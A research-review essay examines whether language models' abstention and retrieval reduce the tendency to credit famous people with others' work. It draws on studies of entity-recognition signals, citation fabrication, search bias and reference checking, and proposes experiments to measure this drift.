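Abstention would work better if models judged their own knowledge accurately, rather than by how famous a name is. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge what they know. The models saw pairs drawn from 430 entities, 30 of them invented, and had to say which they knew more about. They could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither.

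The three models' rankings correlated strongly with one another (about 0.90), but each model's ranking had almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.04) with how well that model had described the entities it knew. The paper concludes that models' claims to know an entity reflect the entity's presence in the training text, not the models' own knowledge.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The score for each description came from a single response and depended on how much detail the reference answer contained. A poor measure of knowledge would correlate weakly with the models' self-assessments even if those assessments were accurate.

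Cases in which fame and knowledge conflicted are more revealing, and fairly reassuring. In these pairs, a model had recognised one entity but not the other, although the other was better known to the full panel of 36 models. The three models claimed to know the better-known entity in only 0–9% of cases. They said they recognised neither in 35–64%, compared with 10–20% when fame and knowledge agreed. The percentages are rough because each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs. In 684 pairs of an invented entity and one the model knew, the models chose the invented one once.

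So these models rarely claimed to know something just because it was famous. But knowing something about a person is different from knowing the fact a user asks for.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler signals. They asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

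Some signals came on almost only for known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and others almost only for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name signal in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly every question about unknown entities and even one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, and in one example the model made up details about a nonexistent player.

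In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Transformer Circuits Thread). When the model is conversing with a user, signals for "can't answer" are on by default, and signals for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar, but it answered for Michael Jordan.

A model can recognize a name but lack the fact it is asked for. When researchers asked a model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a very famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Some of the model's internal signals for known names were active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough,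 the model declined to name a paper.

If this happens generally, abstention will remove errors about obscure people and leave those about famous ones. This pattern would also fit the finding by Cheang and colleagues that, inside a model, errors based on real associations look much like correct recall. But the Karpathy error is not a clear case of drift toward a more prominent person, because one of the paper's real authors is Geoffrey Hinton, who is better known than Karpathy.

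The question also contained the familiar name, whereas a question about who wrote a paper usually contains only a title, so a refusal may depend on whether the title seems familiar. An obscure paper with a title similar to a famous paper's, such as Yi Tay's paper on scaling laws, could be especially risky, because the wording might switch off the refusal even if the model cannot recall the author. This is a guess, and the mechanism is only partly understood. The Anthropic team had to change the signals by large amounts to get interesting effects, and turning on the unknown-name signals did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

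A signal that the answer itself is wrong would be more useful than a signal that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found an uncertainty signal in an older Gemma model that distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. A filter with that score would still let many wrong answers through. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found signals for the polite and apologetic wording of refusals but none that marked confabulation, though one failed search in small models does not rule out such a signal.

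### How often models decline, from obscure to famous

The clearest figures by popularity come from the 258 news events in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. The prompt told the 36 models to answer "unknown" if they did not recognise an event. The last column covers replies that contained no specific, correct fact beyond what the prompt had already given:

| First-year Wikipedia page views | Recognised | Declined | Answered without recognising |
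|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth (about 2,400) | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Fifth tenth (about 68,000) | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Highest tenth (about 3.3 million) | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Models refuse less often as they recognise more events, so the relevant measure for drift is how often they decline when they would otherwise fail. For the least-viewed 30% of events, models declined in about 32% of the cases where they did not recognise the event. For the most-viewed 30%, the share was about 15%, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. This supports the worry that abstention catches failures more often on obscure subjects. However, some of the failures where the model did not decline were vague rather than false, and the figures are grouped by the popularity of the event in the question, not of a wrong name in the answer.

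Models are not always cautious about obscure subjects. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models were more likely to decline questions about invented items than about real but niche ones in the arts and research. It suggests that niche entities leave some traces in the training data. Questions about little-known authors may therefore be the most likely to get wrong answers, because the training data contains enough about these authors for a model to attempt an answer but too little for it to answer correctly.

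How often a model declines to answer can depend more on the model than on the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined 36–49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one made declining the best response, but it raised the rate of declining by only 5 percentage points on average. Removing the right answer would make little difference if the models already could not answer many of the questions. Still, abstention that depends so little on whether a right answer is available works rather like discarding answers at random. It reduces the number of false credits without changing the share that go to famous entities.

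A refusal can still contain a false attribution. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a manual check of 64 responses in which models declined to describe nonexistent concepts. In 36% of them, the model still made specific factual claims about related concepts. These claims were not necessarily false, but a user would need to check them.

### Keeping only the references that models agree on

Another approach is to check for agreement between answers instead of relying on confidence. In Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 16.5% of the works that only one of the ten models named were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that at least three named. Asking one model the same question three times also helped: 88.9% of the works that appeared at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Invented references vary from one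 attempt to the next, while a model tends to repeat a reference it has stored.

These filters can confirm that a work exists without confirming who wrote it. Naser's filter gave 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepted any reference that scored 80 or more. A reference with the exact title and the right year could therefore pass without a single correct author.

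Naser did not test whether agreement also selects the most-cited works, but there is good reason to expect it. If each of ten models independently has a chance p of naming a work, the chance that at least three name it is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8

Suppose p is 50% for a classic and 5% for a real but lesser-known paper. The classic passes the filter 94.5% of the time and the other paper 1.2% of the time, so the filter turns a tenfold advantage into an eightyfold one, even though both papers exist. Requiring the same model to name a work in two out of three attempts has a similar effect, with pass rates of 50% and 0.7%.

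Real models are not independent, and their overlaps hint at the same problem. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more of their references than most pairs did, and they also cited the most famous work, so counting them as separate votes would favour well-known papers. Claude Haiku 4.5, which cited some of the least famous work, overlapped least with the others, so the filter would probably discard more of its suggestions. Discarding them would often be right, since it also had the highest failure rate.

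Naser also trained a program to spot false references from their text alone. It scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, partly because false references listed fewer authors and rarely included "et al." Such a filter would probably wrongly flag real single-author papers more often than others. Sole authors also lose credit most often when models add names to short author lists.

### Fewer false credits or more coverage

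Abstention can prevent many errors with little loss of correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama got 30% wrong and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

When a question has one right answer, such as who wrote a particular paper, declining to answer is usually better for a little-known author than guessing, because a user given a false name may stop looking for the right one. In the example of the 100 papers, moving from no threshold to the 50% threshold loses about 11 right answers for A. It loses less than half of one for all the other authors together, because the model's guesses about their papers were almost never right. The model also stops attributing about 19 of their papers to A.

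In practice, confidence thresholds also discard correct answers that have low confidence, and many of those will be about obscure people. The problem is worse when someone asks for a reading list or for experts on a topic. The model can then leave out every low-confidence name, and the user sees a shorter list of familiar names with no sign that anything is missing. In these lists, abstention could easily reduce errors while skewing the selection further toward well-known people.

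Researchers could settle whether abstention reduces drift by comparing errors before and after it at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. They would first make a model answer every question and record its confidence, then keep only the most confident 80% of answers, then 60%, then 40%. At each step, they would calculate net drift among the errors, and count the false credits to more prominent people and the correct answers that name obscure people.

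The natural baseline for abstention is discarding the same number of answers at random, which on average leaves net drift unchanged. If the errors left after applying a confidence threshold have lower net drift than those left after random discarding, abstention reduces the drift as well as the number of errors. If they have higher net drift, it has the same effect as the 30% threshold in the example. Ni and colleagues recorded answers, confidence and popularity for about 26,000 questions, so they may be able to make this comparison without new tests.

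To test whether abstention reduces the drift, researchers would need to compare questions whose right answers are about equally prominent. A confidence threshold will probably remove more of the questions with obscure answers, and errors on the remaining questions are less likely to name someone more famous than the right answer. Net drift could then fall even if the model's preference for famous names had not changed.

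## Whether retrieval reduces the drift

Retrieval means looking up documents and giving them to the model before it answers. If the documents contain the right name, the model does not have to guess, so retrieval should prevent many false attributions. It is unknown whether the remaining errors lean less toward prominent people, because nobody seems to have compared them with errors made without retrieval. Selection skew is a separate problem that can persist even if a tool stops inventing references altogether.

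Prominence can affect the result when the model decides whether to search, when the search program picks documents, and when the model chooses which of those documents to use.

### Whether the model searches at all

An influential early test of when to search comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Its PopQA questions cover about 14,000 facts of 16 types, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. The researchers sampled the facts from Wikidata, a public database, so many of them concern little-known subjects. Ten models answered from memory, then answered again with one Wikipedia paragraph that a search program had picked. These are the results for a version of GPT-3, the strongest model in the test:

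| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a much smaller model with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it. For popular subjects, models answering from memory did as well as or better than models using retrieval. Retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10% of cases. In those cases, the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

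The researchers therefore had models search only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write some background paragraphs itself, got 46.5% of the questions right, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

PopQA can't show whether retrieval reduces drift, because it records the popularity of each question's subject but not of the wrong answers. The popularity threshold can also fail on questions about who made something. A rule based on the popularity of the Tianshou library, for example, might skip the search even though few models can name the library's creator.

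The models in that test are now old. Newer models store far more facts, but Calderon and colleagues found that they still have trouble recalling obscure ones. Searching is therefore probably still most useful for obscure subjects, though it may now often help a model recall a fact it has already stored instead of supplying a new one.

Current chatbots usually decide for themselves when to search. If a familiar name can stop a model from declining a question, as in the Karpathy example, it might also stop the model from searching, though this is only a guess. Having a search tool doesn't guarantee that every reference comes from a search. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5 had web search but still fabricated references when asked for long lists on emerging topics in cardiology,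 probably because it filled out the lists from memory.

### What the search returns

Search programs can also be worse at finding obscure entities. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, compared two kinds of program on a set of simple questions called EntityQuestions. One kind matches the words in the question to the words in a passage. The other, a dense retriever, turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The table shows how often the top 20 passages included one with the answer:

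| Questions | Dense retriever | Word matching |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, a standard set | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average of 24 types | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Who created something | 54.1% | 72.6% |
| Where someone was born | 25.4% | 75.3% |

The dense retriever did well on the most common entities but got worse quickly on rarer ones. Word matching was less sensitive to rarity, probably because an unusual surname is an excellent search term. A dense retriever has to learn to represent the name, and it may place an unfamiliar person's page close to thousands of similar biographies.

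Training can largely fix this for one type of question. After training on birthplace questions, the dense retriever found the answer 74% of the time, even for people whose names shared no words with the training examples. But its score on the standard set fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

This retriever is also old, and a newer dense one beat word matching on PopQA overall, though not for the least popular entities. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2024) reports more accurate answers from a method that looks up the entities named in the question instead of searching for similar text. That should help with a question about a film's director, but less with an unattributed quotation, which may not name anyone.

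A search that works better for prominent people can increase drift while preventing most errors. Take the earlier example of 100 papers, half of them by author A, in which the model recalls 55% of A's papers and 25% of the others. It now searches whenever recall fails, and guesses in proportion to output if the search fails too. These are the averages per 100 papers:

| What the search finds | All errors | Wrongly credits A | Takes credit from A | A's net gain |
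|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 80% of everyone's papers | 9.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 90% of A's papers, 50% of the others' | 19.7 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 8.3 |

An even search that finds 80% of papers removes 80% of A's net gain. The uneven search prevents more than half of the errors but leaves A with slightly more undeserved credit than no search would. This happens because it corrects nearly all the mistakes that hurt A but only half of those that help A.

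Some academic search tools return much better-known articles than others. Di Febo and colleagues put questions on four cardiology topics to five tools and collected up to ten articles per query. The median article from PubMed, the standard biomedical database, had 31 citations, compared with 45 for Scite, 97 for Elicit, 102 for Consensus and 130 for ChatGPT-5. The articles from PubMed and ChatGPT-5 were of similar age, so age does not explain the difference in their citations.

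ChatGPT-5 might have returned more heavily cited articles because its results were more relevant. Three experts, who did not know which tool had found each article, judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's results relevant but only 20% of Scite's. A tool that is good at finding the landmark trials on a topic will return heavily cited articles. The study did not compare the citations of articles that the experts considered equally relevant, so it shows that ChatGPT-5 found better-known work, but not that it passed over equally good work that was less known.

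Some tools favour highly cited work by design. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions using 45 million open-access papers. Part of its search retrieves the ten most-cited papers for each keyword, and the system also uses citation counts when it ranks all the passages it has found. The main search compares only the text, so it can still find an uncited paper, but that paper must be more relevant than a famous one to rank equally. Using citation counts may well help filter out poor work, but it also builds cumulative advantage into the tool.

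Retrieval doesn't always return famous papers, though. *Making AI citations count with Asta* lists the papers cited most by Asta, a research tool from Ai2, a research institute that helped build OpenScholar. In materials science, the famous AlphaFold paper on protein structures leads with 82 citations, but a *Micromachines* article about a 3D-printed bioreactor is next with 67. These counts depend heavily on what users asked.

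### Which results the model uses

Even if the search returns a fair mix of documents, the model may prefer some of them for the wrong reasons. In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) tested whether the gender of authors' names affects the choice. The experiment gave four models the titles and abstracts of 660 papers from 22 fields. For each paper, the models usually had to choose the ten most relevant works from 20 to 48 of its real references. Every reference appeared under both male and female invented author names, so differences in content could not explain the result.

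The main measure was

(m − f) ÷ (m + f)

where m is how often the model selected a reference when it had male names, and f is how often it did so when the names were female. GPT-4o scored 0.042 when the experiment compared men and women who were each in the minority on their lists. It therefore chose a reference about 9% more often with male names. When each gender was in the majority, the difference was only about 2%. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet instead favoured whichever gender was more common on the list, by roughly 3% to 6%.

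None of the models showed a significant preference when half the names on the list were male. GPT-4o's result is puzzling because a simple preference for male names should also appear on balanced lists. Telling the models not to favour men or the majority made little difference. Removing the names would be a more reliable fix, and a model rarely needs them to judge whether a paper is relevant.

All the names were invented, so the experiment could not test for a preference for famous researchers. The same design could do so if each reference appeared sometimes with a famous author's name or a high citation count and sometimes without.

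*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) is the closest test of status, and it found no effect. The benchmark showed seven models true and false claims, some with citations attached, and varied the prestige of the venues in the fabricated citations, including obscure journals and *Nature*. Error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points across four levels of prestige, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model.

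This is fairly good evidence that a venue's prestige doesn't make models more likely to accept a claim. But the models were never given a choice between a prestigious source and an obscure one, and the authors' surnames came from a general list. A model could still cite well-known papers more often even if a journal's reputation has no effect on which claims it accepts.

The presence of a citation did affect the models' judgement. Error rates were 3 to 22 points higher for true claims with a fabricated citation than for true claims without one. This result, like those with misleading paragraphs in PopQA, suggests that a poor source can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one.

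Hiding names and citation counts might not remove the skew, because models may recognise well-known work or prefer the kinds of topics that attract citations. In the eleven-round simulation, models favoured much the same papers without seeing the real names or counts.

### How much fabrication survives

Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its citations without retrieval. OpenScholar largely avoids inventing works because it cites passages it has retrieved, but those passages may not support what it writes. To measure this, Asai and colleagues combined how many statements had adequate support and how many citations were relevant into one score. On questions that required several papers, versions of OpenScholar scored between 38% and 63%, compared with less than 1% for GPT-4o alone.

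The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Nature Asia's announcement (2026), the researchers emphasise that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Commercial tools have similar limits. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search databases of real cases. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. These figures include false statements about the law and citations to real sources that do not support the answer, so the rate of invented cases was lower.

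Stricter designs can entirely prevent invented citations. In *ReCite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that adds citations to a draft, choosing only from papers in the Semantic Scholar database. They tested it on 200 paragraphs from computer-science papers with the citations removed. The best version scored 39% for putting citations in the right places and choosing exactly the works the human authors had cited, compared with 33% for the best competing model.

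Many of the other papers the model chose may also have been suitable, so the 39% figure does not mean that the rest were errors. But the model is shown each candidate's citation count while deciding, so it could favour famous papers even if it never fabricated one. The main results do not compare the fame of the papers it chose with that of the originals.

### Copying the record instead of rewriting it

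A model can also find the right paper and then get the author wrong while writing out the reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested a way to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer-science papers from vague descriptions, such as a surname, a topic and a year. It used either ordinary web search or DBLP, a large computer-science bibliography. In one setup with DBLP, the model wrote the reference itself. In the other, it only chose the record, and the software copied the details straight into a file. These are averages over three runs:

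| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The model changed some unfamiliar names to more common ones even when it could look up the right name through web search. For example, it turned "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". This is a small-scale version of what the frequency view predicts.

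Copying the record prevents such changes. If the model has picked the right paper and the database is correct, the right authors get the credit, however obscure they are. But the share of wrong papers hardly changed between setups. Szeider attributes these errors to descriptions that fit several papers, and in those cases a preference for well-known work could decide the choice. The study did not compare the citation counts of the wrong and right papers. With about 16 wrong papers per run, such a comparison could detect only a strong drift.

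### One reference list before and after checking

The simplest safeguard is to look up every reference and delete those without a matching record. A list of 30 references shows what this can and cannot change. Suppose a model writes it from memory with about the accuracy and skew that Algaba and colleagues found for GPT-4o, so that 43% of the works exist and 60% of those are in the most-cited 1%, compared with 30% on a human list:

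| List | Invented | Real, top 1% | Real, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first list | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| After the check deletes inventions | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| After the model refills the list and passes the check | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Typical human list | 0 | 9 | 21 |

The check works perfectly and removes all 17 invented references. Famous papers make up about 60% of the real references before and after the check, so the selection skew does not change. If the model then keeps suggesting works until the list has 30 real ones, the list gives the top papers twice as many citations as a human list would. Many of the replacements add citations to papers that already have the most, whereas the invented references credited nobody's real work.

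The example assumes the replacements are as skewed as the first batch. They could be less skewed if the model names the most obvious papers first and then has to name less obvious ones. Searching for replacements could also broaden the list, depending on how the search ranks its results.

A loose check, like Naser's filter, can pass a citation that lists the wrong authors for a real paper. A check that requires a perfect match will delete real works because of small errors in their citations. Databases also have gaps, especially for books and for work in languages other than English, so a strict check would wrongly delete some of these works and could make a list more skewed.

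Outside scholarship there is often no reliable record to check against. A search for the source of a popular quotation may return dozens of pages that credit Churchill and only one that traces it to somebody else. Retrieval could then reinforce people's own drift toward famous names, because the model would have documents to support the wrong one.

### Whether retrieval widens the range of answers

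If retrieval exposes a model to more sources, it might also bring in less familiar material. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested this with 27 models and 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They broke 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ p × log p)

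where p is the share of claims in each group. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. In the example of 100 papers, 51 authors share the credit, but because A has half of it, this formula gives only about 14.

Retrieval raised the average diversity of the models' claims from about 940, when they answered from memory, to 1,600. GPT-5 did best, at 2,621, but the web pages from an ordinary Google search scored 3,110. The comparison is not quite even, because the Google search used up to 40 pages per topic and the models' retrieval used only 20.

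Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more variety from retrieval than those from the other countries. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied (correlation 0.73). Retrieval can therefore widen the gap between well-documented and poorly documented places even as it adds variety everywhere. Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, which may have limited what they found about some countries.

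Greater variety does not necessarily mean fairer attribution. A model could make many more claims about the invention of the radio while still giving Marconi all the credit. The study also did not score whether the claims were true, and it left out topics without a reasonably developed Wikipedia article. The study is good evidence that retrieval broadens what models write about fairly well-known subjects, but it provides little evidence about who gets credit for obscure work.

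### The trial that is missing

PopQA and EntityQuestions both relate accuracy to the subject's popularity. The cardiology study comes closest to what is needed, because it measured each article's relevance and citations. Researchers could extend it without new searches by comparing articles that the experts gave the same relevance score. If ChatGPT-5's articles still had more citations than PubMed's, that would be much better evidence of selection skew.

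Testing whether retrieval reduces drift requires a separate trial. Researchers could run the authorship experiment proposed earlier under three conditions: without search, with search available, and with a search run for every question. As with abstention, they should compare questions whose right answers are about equally prominent.

The records should show whether each error arose because the model did not search, because the search did not return the right author, or because the model named someone else even though the right author was in its results. If the drift came mainly from questions the model did not search, developers could make it search more often. If it came from searches that missed obscure authors, they would need a better search program. Drift would be hardest to fix if it came from errors where the right author was in the results, because neither more searches nor a better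 search program would remove it.
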